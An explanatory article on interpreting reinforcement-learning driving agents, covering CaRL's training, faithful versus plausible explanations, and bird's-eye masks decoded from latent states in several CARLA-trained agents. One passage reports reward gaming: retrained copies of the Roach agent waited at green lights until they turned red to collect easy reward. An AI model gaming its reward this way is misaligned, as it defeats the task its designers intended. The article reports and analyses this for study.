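# Interpreting reinforcement-learning driving agents: visual explanations and semantic bird's-eye masks

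## What is a reinforcement-learning driving agent, and what does interpreting it mean?

A reinforcement-learning driving agent is a computer program that learns to steer, accelerate and brake by trial and error. During training, the agent drives, almost always in a simulator, and receives a number called the reward after each action. The training procedure then adjusts the agent so that it becomes more likely to take actions that bring more reward over time. Training produces a policy, a function that turns what the agent observes into a driving action. The policy is usually a neural network, with about two million adjustable numbers in a small planner and around a billion in a driving model built on a language model. Nobody can tell from those numbers why the car brakes at one crossing and drives through another.

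Interpreting such an agent means explaining, in terms a person can follow, how its observations lead to its actions. The wider field is called explainable reinforcement learning, and Saulières (2026) reviewed more than 250 papers on it in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*. Errors are more serious in driving because a wrong explanation of a car's behaviour can lead someone to believe that an unsafe car is safe.

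### One agent, one time step

Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025), in *CaRL*, used reinforcement learning (RL) to train a driving agent. The agent is small enough to follow through a single step, which lasts a tenth of a second in training.

The step begins with an observation, which for CaRL is mainly a top-down image of 256 by 256 pixels with ten layers: the road, the planned route, lane markings, vehicles, pedestrians, traffic lights, stop signs, speed signs, static objects and road shoulders. CaRL also receives a few numbers, including the car's speed, the speed limit and the last steering and pedal commands. The network compresses the image, encodes the numbers separately and merges the two into one vector, called the latent state. The rest of the network computes everything from this vector. CaRL's latent state summarises only the present moment, while other agents carry a memory from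 step to step. In *Interpretable End-to-end Urban Autonomous Driving with Latent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Li and Tomizuka, 2020), the agent's latent state summarises a history of camera and lidar images.

From the latent state the network computes a probability distribution over actions. One number sets the steering and another sets throttle or brake, each between −1 and 1. In symbols, the policy $\pi$ with adjustable numbers $\theta$ gives

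$$a_t \sim \pi_\theta(a \mid o_t),$$

which reads: the action at time $t$ is a draw from the distribution that the policy assigns to the observation $o_t$. Random draws let the agent try things out during training. In tests, CaRL simply takes the mean of the distribution.

The simulator moves the world forward and returns a reward. CaRL's reward is

$$r_t = RC_t \cdot \prod p_t - T.$$

Here $RC_t$ is the percentage of the route that the car covered in this step. The factors $p_t$ lie between 0 and 1 and reduce the reward when the car commits lesser faults, such as speeding or straying from the lane centre. A collision or a red-light violation ends the drive and subtracts a further $T = 1$ from the reward. On a one-kilometre route, a car travelling at 36 km/h covers one metre per step, or 0.1 per cent of the route, and receives a reward of 0.1. If it is 4 km/h over the limit, the speeding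 factor is one half and the reward drops to 0.05.

A single reward says little about good driving, because braking now may pay off only seconds later. RL therefore aims at the discounted return, the sum of all future rewards with distant ones counting for less:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

With CaRL's discount factor $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward ten seconds away counts for about 37 per cent of an immediate one. The Q-value of an action is the return to expect after taking that action in situation $s$ and following the policy from then on:

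$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left(G_t \mid s_t = s,\ a_t = a\right).$$

The value of a situation, $V^\pi(s)$, is the expected return when the policy chooses every action, including the first. Some RL methods learn only Q-values and pick the action with the highest one.

CaRL belongs to the actor-critic family, which trains two things side by side. The actor is the policy. The critic estimates values and serves as a yardstick for the actor. Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon (2025), in *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, give the simplest form of the comparison, called the advantage:

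$$A_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t).$$

If the car brakes and things then go better than the critic had estimated, $A_t$ is positive and training raises the probability of braking in similar situations, while a worse result lowers it. CaRL uses a version of this estimate that covers more future steps, with an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO). PPO keeps each round of updates small by removing any benefit from changing an action's probability by more than about a tenth. In each round, 128 simulators run for 512 steps each, and then PPO updates the network. This repeats until the agent has gone through 300 million steps, or about 8,300 hours of simulated driving.

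The critic often receives information that the actor never gets. CaRL's critic, for instance, receives the remaining length of the route. The trained agent also drives without the critic. A picture of what the critic responds to therefore doesn't show what the policy responds to.

### What the agent takes in, and what CARLA supplies

Driving agents take different kinds of input, and the input limits what an explanation can refer to. Some agents use camera or lidar images, which are closest to what a real car has. An explanation of their behavior can at first refer only to pixels, and someone has to work out which object the pixels belong to. In a bird's-eye image such as CaRL's, the objects are already labeled, so an explanation can refer to the route layer or the pedestrian layer. The other common input is a list of objects. PlanT, an imitation-trained planner that Jaeger and colleagues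 retrained for comparison, receives each car or pedestrian as a box with a position, heading, speed and size, so an explanation can identify a single vehicle.

Researchers call labelled inputs of these kinds "privileged", meaning that they come from the simulator's own records and are free of the mistakes a camera-based system would make in finding the objects. CaRL does no perception, so an explanation of it tells us nothing about perception errors.

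Most of the records in this literature come from CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues (2017) introduced it in *CARLA* and used it to compare three ways of building a driver: a classic chain of separate modules, a network trained by imitation and a network trained by RL. According to CARLA's documentation, current versions render cities, highways and rural roads with traffic, pedestrians and weather. They also supply camera, lidar and radar data, along with the ground truth, meaning the true identity and position of everything in the scene. Researchers control all of this with code, so they can stage a near-collision that would be too dangerous on a road. They can also rerun a scene with one thing changed, which makes a simulator so useful for checking explanations.

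### Learning from reward and learning from examples

Much of the evidence on how driving networks work comes from policies that never received a reward. Imitation learning trains a policy to copy the recorded actions of an expert driver. In the notation of Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, it solves

$$\min_\theta \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L\left(y_i, \pi_\theta(o_i)\right),$$

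where $y_i$ is what the expert did at observation $o_i$ and $L$ measures how far the policy's output is from it.

Copying an expert is simple and scales with data, but its weakness appears in closed-loop tests, where the agent's actions change what it encounters next. If the car drifts slightly from the lane centre, the agent sees a view that is rare in the expert's recordings and errs a little more, and the errors can build up until the car leaves the road. The copying objective also fails to capture some differences that matter. Yang and colleagues point out that two planned paths can be equally far from the expert's even if one is smooth and the other is full of hard braking.

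RL trains on the situations that the agent's own driving produces, so the agent practices recovering from its mistakes. Jaeger and colleagues' results on nuPlan, a simulator built from recorded real traffic, are consistent with this. Diffusion Planner, trained by imitation, scored 89.6 out of 100 when the other cars replayed their recorded paths and 82.7 when they reacted to the agent. CaRL, trained by RL, scored 91.3 and 90.6. On their CARLA benchmark, however, CaRL's driving score (route completion reduced for every infraction) was 64, only two points above PlanT's, and a planner made of hand-written rules, with extra information about the scenarios, scored 73.

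The training method affects how we explain a policy's odd habits. An imitation-trained policy may have picked up a habit from the recordings, while an RL policy may have learned it because of the reward, even if no human driver ever showed it.

Many recent systems combine RL with imitation. In *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026) first train a teacher by RL on object and map data, in a simulator where copies of the policy control all the traffic. A second network, which does the final driving, then learns from rendered images to imitate the teacher in situations that arise from its own driving. Neither network is trained to copy human driving.

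### Where driving research uses RL

In 2025 and 2026, RL appears in three main places. One is planners that run in a simulator, such as CaRL. Jaeger and colleagues leave the transfer to real cars to future work.

Reinforcement-learning agents also drive in racing games. In *A Champion-level Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Competitive Racing in Gran Turismo*, Lee, Seno and colleagues (2025) trained an agent for the console game *Gran Turismo 7*. It drives using a 64-by-64-pixel forward view and the car's motion sensors. A recurrent memory retains information about opponents and track layout that have passed out of view. Starting last of twenty cars, the agent consistently beat the game's built-in drivers, and by larger margins than a human champion did. Researchers have also applied heat maps to racing agents of this sort, which suit the method because their input is an ordinary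 picture.

The most active area now is using RL to further train large driving models, which typically combine vision and language and learn first by imitation. *FocusDrive* (2026) has the model generate several plans for the same scene, scores each for collision avoidance, staying on the road, comfort and progress, and reinforces the plans that score above the group's average. *CLEAR* (Shi, Cai and colleagues, 2026) has the model drive in CARLA. On a set of long, difficult routes, RL raised the imitation-trained model's driving score from 18.43 to 39.89.

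Closed-loop training, in which the model experiences the consequences of its actions, seems important here. In *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), the driving model AutoVLA safely handled 59.5 per cent of a set of difficult encounters before further training. Further training without closed-loop driving reduced this to 22.7 per cent, while two rounds with closed-loop driving brought it to 78.5 per cent. Another model, ReCogDrive, improved with both kinds of training.

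The label "RL-trained" can be misleading because RL may have trained only part of the network. Shi and colleagues froze the vision and language networks during the RL stage and trained only a small added policy, which adjusts the path and speed that the frozen model proposes. Anyone studying that model's visual features would therefore be studying the effects of imitation learning.

### Three questions an explanation may answer

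Saulières sorts explanations by whether they cover a whole policy, a stretch of driving or a single action. Explanations of driving agents also differ in the kind of claim they contain, and the three kinds are easy to confuse.

An explanation may describe what the agent represents. If a researcher can recover a cyclist's position from the latent state, the network has kept that information. The information may still have no influence on the steering, because a network can keep a good deal of information that it never uses to choose an action.

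An interpretation may identify what the action depends on. Jaeger and colleagues trained an agent on a bird's-eye image that included a route drawn by a planner. The agent stayed in the planner's lane even where the reward let it choose another, and it changed lanes where the planner did, sometimes into other cars. They suspected that the policy was following the drawn route and ignoring the road and lane markings. So they trained an agent whose input showed the route only inside intersections, and this agent chose its own lanes. In their comparison, it had about a third fewer collisions with vehicles, but it sometimes took wrong turns at intersections, which the earlier agent had not done. The new input also had a wider field of view, so the whole drop in collisions cannot be attributed to the route change.

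Interpreting an agent can also mean explaining why training produced that dependence. Roach, an earlier RL agent, earned reward at every step for matching a target speed, which was zero at a red light. When Jaeger and colleagues retrained it, some copies learned to wait at green lights until they turned red, because they could then earn easy reward for standing still without risking a crash. A heat map over the traffic light could at best have shown that the light mattered. The habit came from the reward formula, so the researchers changed the formula to fix it.

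### Plausible, faithful, and how to tell

Suppose an agent brakes as it approaches a crossing, and a saliency map highlights a pedestrian at the kerb. A saliency map is a heat map over the input that shows how strongly each part affects the network's output by some stated measure. An engineer then reloads the same moment in the simulator and deletes only the pedestrian. The agent brakes exactly as hard as before, even though the obvious reading of the map is that it braked for the pedestrian.

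The explanation was plausible, meaning that it looked sensible to a person, but it was not faithful, because it did not match what actually produced the braking. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) drew this distinction for language software in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. They warned that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, since people will act on it. Their example is a judge who relies on a program's stated grounds for predicting that a defendant will reoffend. An engineer who approves a car because of a heat map is in a similar position.

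Deleting the pedestrian is an intervention, a deliberate change to the scene, the network or the training, made to see whether the action changes. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) concludes from earlier work that explanations need to be tested by systematic intervention rather than judged by a reader's impression. But no intervention shows the network's reasoning directly. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes all tests of faithfulness as proxies that rest on differing assumptions, and their results can vary between tasks or models.

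The crossing example shows how a test can rest on an unnoticed assumption. If the traffic light was also red, the agent may have had two sufficient causes for braking, and removing either one alone would not change the braking. The engineer has to turn the light green and run the scene twice more, once with the pedestrian and once without. If the car now brakes only when the pedestrian is there, the heat map had highlighted something that does control the brakes, and the first test missed it.

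## How is a bird's-eye mask decoded from an agent's internal state?

An engineer may want to know whether the agent registered a pedestrian before asking whether the pedestrian made the car brake. The camera image cannot show this, because the network compresses the image into a latent state, a much shorter list of numbers, and may lose the pedestrian in the process. Researchers can train an additional network, called a decoder, to turn the latent state into a semantic bird's-eye mask, a top-down picture in which colours stand for road, route, other road users and the agent's own car. A person can then compare the mask with the true scene and see what is missing.

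Chen and colleagues built an RL driving agent with such a decoder in 2020 and published the work in a journal in 2022. Earlier explanations of driving networks were mostly heat maps over the camera image. Chen and colleagues called the information in these "rather weak" because it mostly shows which part of the image the network attends to. Their agent instead produces a bird's-eye mask from sensor data. According to Delavari and colleagues, a growing number of agents take bird's-eye images as input. The agent in *DriveVLM-RL* (2026), for example, receives a mask made from CARLA's own labels.

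### From sensor images to a mask

The agent has a front camera and a lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses. The camera supplies a colour image of 64 by 64 pixels. Software projects the lidar points onto the ground to make a second image of the same size, which uses red and green to distinguish points at ground level from points above it and shows the planned route in blue. The camera gives a better view of the road, while the lidar gives accurate positions of obstacles on all sides.

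At each time step a network called a filter combines three things: the previous latent state $z_t$, the action $a_t$ that the agent has just taken, and the new images $x_{t+1}$. Its output is a probability distribution over the new latent state,

$$q(z_{t+1} \mid z_t, x_{t+1}, a_t).$$

Five convolutional layers, which scan an image for local patterns, reduce the images to 256 features. Two more layers combine these features with the previous latent state and the action to produce a distribution, from which the filter samples the new latent state. At the first step there is no history, so the filter uses only the images.

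The latent state has two parts, of 32 and 256 numbers. The two sensor images together contain 24,576 numbers, so the filter compresses its input about 85-fold. Because each latent state depends on the previous one, it can also retain information about something the sensors no longer detect, such as a car that has just disappeared behind a truck.

Several networks take this vector as input. The policy, a small network with two hidden layers, turns it into a driving command. One set of decoding layers reconstructs the camera and lidar images, and another produces the mask. The policy never receives the mask, so removing the mask decoder after training would not change how the car drives. A correct mask therefore doesn't show whether the policy uses the information in it.

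The mask is itself a 64-by-64 colour image, made up of four layers:

- the map, with drivable areas and lane markings;
- the route, as a thick blue line;
- other road users, as green boxes that include their recent past positions;
- the agent's own car, as a red box.

Some of these layers are more informative about perception than others. The route is already drawn in blue on the lidar image that enters the network, so the decoder has to do little more than copy it. Other vehicles and lane markings are a harder test, because the network has to extract them from raw sensor data. Traffic lights have no layer, so a mask can't show whether the agent has detected a red one.

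To train the decoder, Chen and colleagues needed the true mask for every moment of driving, which CARLA can supply from its records. Once trained, the decoder uses only the latent state, and the published figures include the true masks only for comparison. On real roads, someone would have to produce the training masks from maps and labelled recordings.

The agent also contains a network that predicts the next latent state from the current state and action, without new images. It is used mainly in training, but it can also help produce masks of the future. On their project page, Chen and colleagues show an example in which the agent receives sensor images for only the first three time steps. The network predicts the later latent states, and the decoder draws a mask at each step. The green boxes marking surrounding vehicles stay close to the vehicles' true positions. The researchers chose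 this single example, and they give no error figure for predicted masks.

### One objective for the model and the policy

Chen and colleagues train the whole agent with one mathematical objective. To do so, they have to express good driving as a probability, just like the sensor images and masks. They introduce a yes-or-no variable $O_t$ that stands for "the agent is acting optimally at time $t$", and set its probability to

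$$p(O_t = 1 \mid z_t, a_t) = \exp(r(z_t, a_t)),$$

where $r$ is the reward. More reward means a higher probability of optimality. Training then aims to make three things as probable as possible, given the agent's actions: the recorded sensor images, the true masks, and optimal driving in the steps that follow.

Nobody can compute this probability exactly, because it would require adding up every possible sequence of latent states. Chen and colleagues instead maximise a lower bound, a quantity that is never larger than the true value and is possible to estimate from samples. The bound separates into a part for the model of the environment and a part for the policy. Leaving out a small term for the first time step, the model part is

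$$\sum_{t=1}^{\tau+1} \log p(x_t \mid z_t) + \sum_{t=1}^{\tau+1} \log p(m_t \mid z_t) - \sum_{t=1}^{\tau} D_{KL}\big(q(z_{t+1} \mid z_t, x_{t+1}, a_t)\,\|\,p(z_{t+1} \mid z_t, a_t)\big),$$

averaged over the latent states that the filter infers. Here $m_t$ is the true mask, and $\tau$, the length of the recorded sequences, is ten.

The sum over $\log p(x_t \mid z_t)$ is larger when the decoder reconstructs the camera and lidar images well, so the latent state must retain the contents of the scene. Reconstruction also provides much more training signal than the reward, since each step has thousands of pixel values to match and only one reward. However, the decoder must also reproduce clouds and building fronts, which are irrelevant to driving.

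The sum over $\log p(m_t \mid z_t)$ does the same for the mask. Because the filter and the mask decoder are trained together, this term changes the latent state as well as the decoded mask. It pushes the network to store information about lanes and vehicles in a form the decoder can use. The mask is therefore partly a result of training the agent to be readable, and a network trained on reward alone might have kept less of this information.

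The last sum contains the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another and is zero when they are identical. Here it compares the latent state that the filter infers after seeing the new images with the state that the prediction network expected beforehand. If a car ahead keeps rolling at a steady speed, the two nearly agree and the penalty is small. If a car suddenly pulls out of a side street, the filter has to add information missing from the prediction, and the penalty grows. Training therefore favours latent states that change predictably, and adding new information is worthwhile only if it improves the reconstructions enough to offset the penalty. A small, distant car covers only a few pixels, so ignoring it barely worsens either reconstruction term.

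The policy part of the objective covers the $H$ steps after the recorded sequence:

$$\sum_{t=\tau+1}^{\tau+H} \big(r(z_t, a_t) - \log \pi(a_t \mid z_t)\big).$$

The first term is ordinary reward. The second, $-\log \pi$, is large when the policy takes an action it had given a low probability, so on average it favours policies that spread their choices. This keeps the agent trying different actions during training. Researchers call the approach maximum-entropy RL because entropy measures how spread out a distribution is.

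To solve this part, Chen and colleagues use soft actor-critic (SAC), an established maximum-entropy algorithm. Its critic learns Q-values by moving them towards the target

$$\hat{Q} = r_t + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\big(\bar{Q}(z_{t+1}, a_{t+1}) - \log \pi(a_{t+1} \mid z_{t+1})\big),$$

where $\bar{Q}$ is a delayed copy of the critic, which keeps the target from shifting too quickly. The actor then raises the probability of actions with high Q-values, while the entropy term stops it from settling on one action too early. The mask appears nowhere in these formulas. It can affect driving only through the latent state that the actor and critic share with the decoder.

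The agent drives in the simulator and stores its experience. Every four simulator steps, training performs one update using batches from this store. The environment model learns from 32 sequences at a time, and the actor and critic learn from batches of 256.

### The reward and the driving test

The reward for each step is

$$r = 200\, r_{\text{collision}} + v_{\text{lon}} + 10\, r_{\text{fast}} + r_{\text{out}} - 5\alpha^2 + 0.2\, r_{\text{lat}} - 0.1.$$

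| Term | When it applies | Effect on the reward |
|---|---|---|
| $200\, r_{\text{collision}}$ | The car collides | −200 |
| $v_{\text{lon}}$ | Always; the car's forward speed | +7 at 7 m/s |
| $10\, r_{\text{fast}}$ | The car exceeds 8 m/s | −10 |
| $r_{\text{out}}$ | The car leaves its lane | −1 |
| $-5\alpha^2$ | Steering, with angle $\alpha$ in radians | −0.05 at 0.1 rad |
| $0.2\, r_{\text{lat}}$ | Cornering, with $r_{\text{lat}} = -\lvert\alpha\rvert v_{\text{lon}}^2$ | −0.98 at 0.1 rad and 7 m/s |
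| $-0.1$ | Always; discourages standing still | −0.1 |

A car driving straight at 7 metres per second therefore earns 6.9 per step. At 9 metres per second the speeding penalty outweighs the extra speed, and the reward falls to −1.1. A collision subtracts as much as the car earns in about 29 steps of clean driving at 7 metres per second, while leaving the lane subtracts only one point per step. Unlike CaRL's reward, the formula has no penalty for running a red light, so the agent had no direct reason to learn what a traffic light means.

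Chen and colleagues trained the agent in one of CARLA's virtual towns, which measures 400 by 400 metres and has about six kilometres of road, including intersections and roundabouts. A hundred other vehicles chose directions at random, slowed for traffic ahead and stopped at red lights. Each drive started from a random position and lasted at most 500 steps of 0.1 seconds each. The agent held each action for four steps during training but chose a new one at every step in the tests.

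The experiments compared three versions of the agent. The full version takes camera and lidar images and learns to generate the mask. The second takes the same images but is trained without the mask and reconstructs only the images. The third takes the true mask as input, as if a perfect perception system had already found every road and vehicle, and reconstructs that mask.

The comparison also included four standard RL algorithms. Deep Q-network (DQN) learns only Q-values. Deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG) adds an actor, and TD3 refines DDPG to correct a tendency to overestimate Q-values. The fourth, SAC, also trains the policy in Chen and colleagues' own agent. All four used the same type of image encoder as the new agent, plus a recurrent memory, but had no decoders.

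Over five training runs each, all three versions of the new agent collected far more reward than the standard algorithms, most of which hardly learned to drive. One of the three versions had no mask, so an agent of this design can drive well without learning one. The advantage more likely comes from the model of the environment, which all three versions learned. The standard algorithms' small memory of 40 units may also account for some of the gap.

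### How accurate are the masks?

Chen and colleagues measured mask quality as the average difference between the decoded mask $\hat{m}$ and the true mask $m$:

$$e = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{\text{sum}\,\lvert \hat{m}_i - m_i \rvert}{W \times H \times C}.$$

The sum runs over all pixels and the $C = 3$ colour values of each pixel, which are scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The mask's width $W$ and height $H$ are both 64. Over $N = 10{,}000$ frames of simulated driving, the error was 0.032. The error would be this large if, for example, 131 of the 4,096 pixels had all three colour values completely wrong and the rest were perfect.

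Chen and colleagues take the average error as a sign of high accuracy, which it is for the image as a whole. It is less reassuring about safety because it weights every pixel equally. Suppose a nearby car fills 20 pixels and the decoder leaves it out, getting one of the three colour channels completely wrong in each of those pixels. The error rises by 20 / (4,096 × 3), or about 0.0016, which is a twentieth of the reported average. A decoder could therefore omit a car from every frame and still score well. A count of missed and misplaced vehicles would be a better measure of danger, but Chen and colleagues do not report one. They also do not report how a blank or average mask would score, which would show how much of the accuracy comes from easy background.

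Chen and colleagues tested the agent in the town where it had trained, which adds to the uncertainty. They point out that the mask shows intersections and roundabouts correctly even though the agent has no stored map and no sensor directly indicates that the car is in one. But after enough driving in that town, the network may have learned the layout of particular junctions and recognised them from the surrounding view. A test in an unfamiliar town would show whether the agent can work out a road layout it has never seen. The other traffic consisted only of vehicles, so the result does not extend to pedestrians, though the mask's design has room for them.

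### Two collisions and their masks

The trained agent still had collisions, and Chen and colleagues use masks to explain two of them. In one, the agent hits another vehicle at an intersection. This vehicle appears as a green box in the true mask but is missing from the decoded mask. They conclude that the agent failed to recognise the vehicle, and suggest that the low resolution of the sensor images caused this, as even a person can hardly see the vehicle in the camera image.

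The other collision involves a vehicle that is partly in the agent's lane. This time the decoded mask includes the vehicle but places it entirely in its own lane, out of the agent's way. Chen and colleagues suspect that the network learned this pattern from the training data, in which nearly all vehicles kept to their lanes. They suggest collecting more varied data.

These explanations are more specific than a heat map. A heat map might have highlighted the second vehicle, suggesting that the agent had handled it correctly, whereas the mask shows an error in its position. The explanations also point to different repairs, with one case calling for sharper sensor images and the other for more examples of badly placed vehicles.

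Chen and colleagues did not test whether these repairs would stop the collisions, so the suggested causes remain guesses. The first diagnosis also assumes that a vehicle missing from the mask is missing from the latent state, but the decoder is a trained network that makes mistakes and may omit something the latent state contains. Two collisions also can't show how often mask errors and collisions occur together. If the decoder also omits vehicles in many drives that end safely, a missing vehicle is weaker evidence about the cause of a crash. Checking this would require comparing the masks from all collisions with those from similar moments without a collision.

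They conclude that the mask explains how the model understands its surroundings, but that the method "does not provide any intuition about how it makes the decisions".

### Drawing the mask from what the policy receives

Chen and colleagues' agent uses the same latent state to rebuild the camera image, draw the mask and drive. Gao, Mu and colleagues (2022) argue in *Enhance Sample Efficiency and Robustness of End-to-end Urban Autonomous Driving* that this is a weakness, because a latent state that can reproduce the camera image has to encode rain, sky and tall buildings. A rainstorm can then change the numbers the policy acts on. Their agent, SEM2, is also trained by RL, but it separates these details from the information needed for driving.

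SEM2 first forms a full latent state from camera and lidar images of 128 by 128 pixels, four times as many pixels as before. A decoder rebuilds the sensor images from this state. A further network, the semantic filter, then extracts a second set of features from it. SEM2 draws the mask from these filtered features, predicts the reward from them, and passes them to the policy and the critic. In symbols, with $h_t$ and $z_t$ as the two parts of the full latent state and $s_t^m$ as the filtered features,

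$$s_t^m \sim S(h_t, z_t), \qquad \hat{m}_t \sim p(m_t \mid s_t^m), \qquad a_t \sim \pi(a_t \mid s_t^m).$$

The part $h_t$ carries information deterministically from one step to the next, and $z_t$ is a random draw that represents what remains uncertain. As in the earlier agent, the mask shows roads, the route, surrounding vehicles and the agent's own car.

This ties the mask more closely to the agent's action, because the decoder now reads exactly the features that the policy receives. The mask can still omit information that the policy uses. The filtered features must also predict the reward, which depends on speed and steering angle, and a top-down picture shows neither.

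SEM2 also trains its driving policy differently, using eight-step sequences generated by its model of the environment. That model learns from experience collected in the simulator. The reward follows Chen and colleagues' formula but adds a penalty for distance from the lane centre and a 10-point penalty for being within eight metres of the vehicle ahead without braking firmly.

Gao and colleagues also addressed the shortage of unusual situations in the training data, which was behind the second collision. Most recorded driving is on straight, quiet roads, and they report that masks are worse in curves and dense traffic. SEM2 therefore keeps separate stores of the moments before collisions and before lane departures. As the agent improves, a growing share of its training examples, up to half, comes from these stores.

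Gao and colleagues mainly compared SEM2 with DreamerV2, a general-purpose RL algorithm that also learns from imagined experience. They gave DreamerV2 a mask decoder too, to keep the comparison fair. On random routes through a CARLA town with 100 other vehicles, DreamerV2 succeeded in 51.0 per cent of drives and collided in 29.0 per cent. SEM2 with the filter but without the special stores succeeded in 64.7 per cent and collided in 26.3 per cent. The full version succeeded in 79.7 per cent and collided in 14.3 per cent. Success was defined leniently, as a total reward above 300 after 500 steps, which a car can reach at a very modest speed if it neither crashes nor leaves its lane.

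Gao and colleagues also trained DreamerV2 with and without a mask decoder, and the decoder made no significant difference to the reward. This is consistent with the success of Chen and colleagues' version without a mask. Gao and colleagues conclude that the decoder mainly helps with interpretability, and that the improvement in driving comes from the filter, which passes on only the information needed for the mask and the reward.

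To test what the filter leaves out, they also put the trained agents into heavy rain and a wet sunset, neither of which had occurred in training, and added random black and white pixels to the camera image. DreamerV2's reward fell by 13 and 16 per cent. SEM2's stayed about the same, rising by 1 to 2 per cent, and the version without the special stores was equally robust. Pictures of the internal numbers are consistent with this, as DreamerV2's latent state changed considerably between clear and bad weather, while SEM2's filtered features changed much less.

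Weather can matter to driving, however, because a wet road lengthens the braking distance. Gao and colleagues therefore reduced the car's braking power in the rain to 70 per cent. The version with only the filter lost 14 per cent of its reward and DreamerV2 lost 3.6 per cent, although the filter-only version still scored higher. The full version lost only 2.1 per cent, which they attribute to the larger distance it keeps. They say the filter alone does not prepare an agent for a change in how the car responds.

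The evidence about the quality of the masks themselves is weaker. Gao and colleagues show true and decoded masks side by side for a straight road, a curve, a drive behind another vehicle and an intersection, and the agent copes well in these examples. They don't report a pixel error or a count of missed vehicles. Even if they did, Chen and colleagues' figure of 0.032 would not be a fair comparison, because Chen and colleagues' masks have a lower resolution and a different agent was driving.

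### Starting from bird's-eye features

In earlier agents, the internal state is a set of numbers with no built-in spatial order, so the decoder has to learn how to lay them out as a map. *ME3-BEV* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent trained with PPO that arranges its visual features as a bird's-eye grid before the policy receives them. The agent uses six cameras around the car and no lidar.

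To convert camera images into a top-down grid, the agent has to estimate how far away things are. For each pixel, a network assigns probabilities to a series of possible distances. If it assigns 70 per cent to ten metres and 30 per cent to twelve, it places the pixel's features at both distances, weighted by those probabilities. The known position and angle of each camera then determine which cell of a 200-by-200 grid each contribution falls into, and the agent adds up the contributions in each cell.

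A second component, a sequence network called Mamba, combines these features with those from earlier moments. It keeps a running summary, and the current input determines how much of the old summary it retains and how much new information it adds. Lu and colleagues chose Mamba because they consider older recurrent networks poor at retaining information over long periods and transformers, the main alternative, too slow for real-time driving.

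A decoder containing a pretrained ResNet, a deep image-recognition network, produces the semantic map from the resulting visual features. The maps are clear but harder to interpret, because a decoder this large may add some of the structure itself, for instance by continuing a lane marking where the features contain only a fragment.

The map also covers only part of what the policy receives. ME3-BEV separately processes camera images, data on the road and the agent's own car, and navigation data, then adds the three results and sends the sum to the policy. The decoder uses only the camera stream. Details such as speed limits and the state of traffic lights come directly from the simulator, so if the agent stops at a red light, the reason may lie entirely in a stream the decoder doesn't use.

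Lu and colleagues trained the agent in one CARLA town and tested it in seven. On average, it collided in 26 per cent of test drives in light traffic and 43 per cent in dense traffic, compared with 81 and 86 per cent for e2e-CLA, an earlier RL agent. They also trained a version without the bird's-eye component. In dense traffic in the training town, this version collided in 86 per cent of drives and had a driving score of 13.1, while the full agent collided in 36 per cent and scored 66.1.

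This large gap is good evidence that arranging the features as a map helps the agent drive, but it does not measure how accurate the decoded maps are.

Lu and colleagues say they offer both qualitative and quantitative insights, but they present only a visual comparison. They place decoded maps next to images from a camera above the car and find that the two agree well in spatial structure, such as road layout, lane markings and static obstacles. Their examples do not include moving vehicles, the main hazard in these tests. Chen and colleagues used their masks to examine two of their agent's collisions, but Lu and colleagues do not examine any collisions this way. Of the three agents, only the one from 2020 has a numerical measure of its masks.

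## Does the decoded mask show what the agent acts on?

Chen and colleagues' agent computes its mask and its driving command separately from the same latent state. One network, $D$, turns the latent state $z_t$ into a mask, and the policy $\pi$ turns it into an action:

$$\hat{m}_t = D(z_t), \qquad a_t \sim \pi(a \mid z_t).$$

The mask $\hat{m}_t$ does not appear in the second formula, so the decoder can draw a car that has no effect on the driving, or leave out a car that makes the agent brake.

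Suppose one number in the latent state rises when the camera image contains the outline of a car ahead, and another rises when many lidar points lie just in front of the agent. The decoder might draw its green box from the camera number while the policy brakes according to the lidar number. In ordinary traffic both numbers rise together, so the agent brakes when the mask shows a car just ahead. If the agent approaches a flat trailer with an unfamiliar outline, the lidar number rises and the agent brakes, but the mask shows an empty road. The opposite could happen with a black car that reflects few laser pulses, which would appear in the mask without making the agent brake.

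Nothing in the training prevents this. The decoder learns to match the true masks and the policy learns to collect reward, but no term in the objective compares the two. Chen and colleagues concede that the mask doesn't explain the agent's decisions. They attribute this to the policy being model-free, meaning it never predicts and compares the outcomes of different actions before choosing one.

The decoded mask may also fail to show what an imitation-trained model acts on. MILE, from Hu, Corrado and colleagues' *Model-Based Imitation Learning for Urban Driving*, learns from recorded expert driving. Its policy acts on a latent state, from which a separate decoder can draw a bird's-eye picture. In Gao and colleagues' RL agent SEM2, the decoder and the policy share the same filtered features but can still rely on different parts of them.

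### Information a network has and information it uses

Researchers who study language models face the same problem with probing classifiers, or probes. A probe is a small network that learns to predict a property, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb, from a larger model's internal numbers. If it predicts well on new examples, the property is decodable, meaning the numbers contain enough information to recover it. A mask decoder is in effect a probe that predicts the colours of 4,096 pixels at once.

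Information can be decoded from a model's latent state without affecting the model's output. Joint training makes this more likely in Chen and colleagues' agent, because the latent state has to hold everything the decoder uses to produce the mask. This may include lane markings on the far side of a junction that don't affect how the agent drives.

A probe may also succeed partly because of what the probe itself has learned. A large enough decoder, for example, could complete lane markings by itself. One check is to train the same probe on an untrained network with random weights. If the probe does nearly as well there, its accuracy is little evidence of what the driving network has learned. A probe's failure doesn't establish that the information is missing, because the policy's own layers may be able to extract information that a simple probe can't.

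### Removing the car, or only its trace

To find out what the policy uses, an engineer has to change something and see whether the action changes. The simplest change in CARLA is to remove the car and replay the same moments. The car has to be absent from the start of the replay because the latent state carries memory and could otherwise retain a trace of it. The agent also has to repeat its original actions up to the moment of comparison, or the two runs would differ for reasons other than the missing car.

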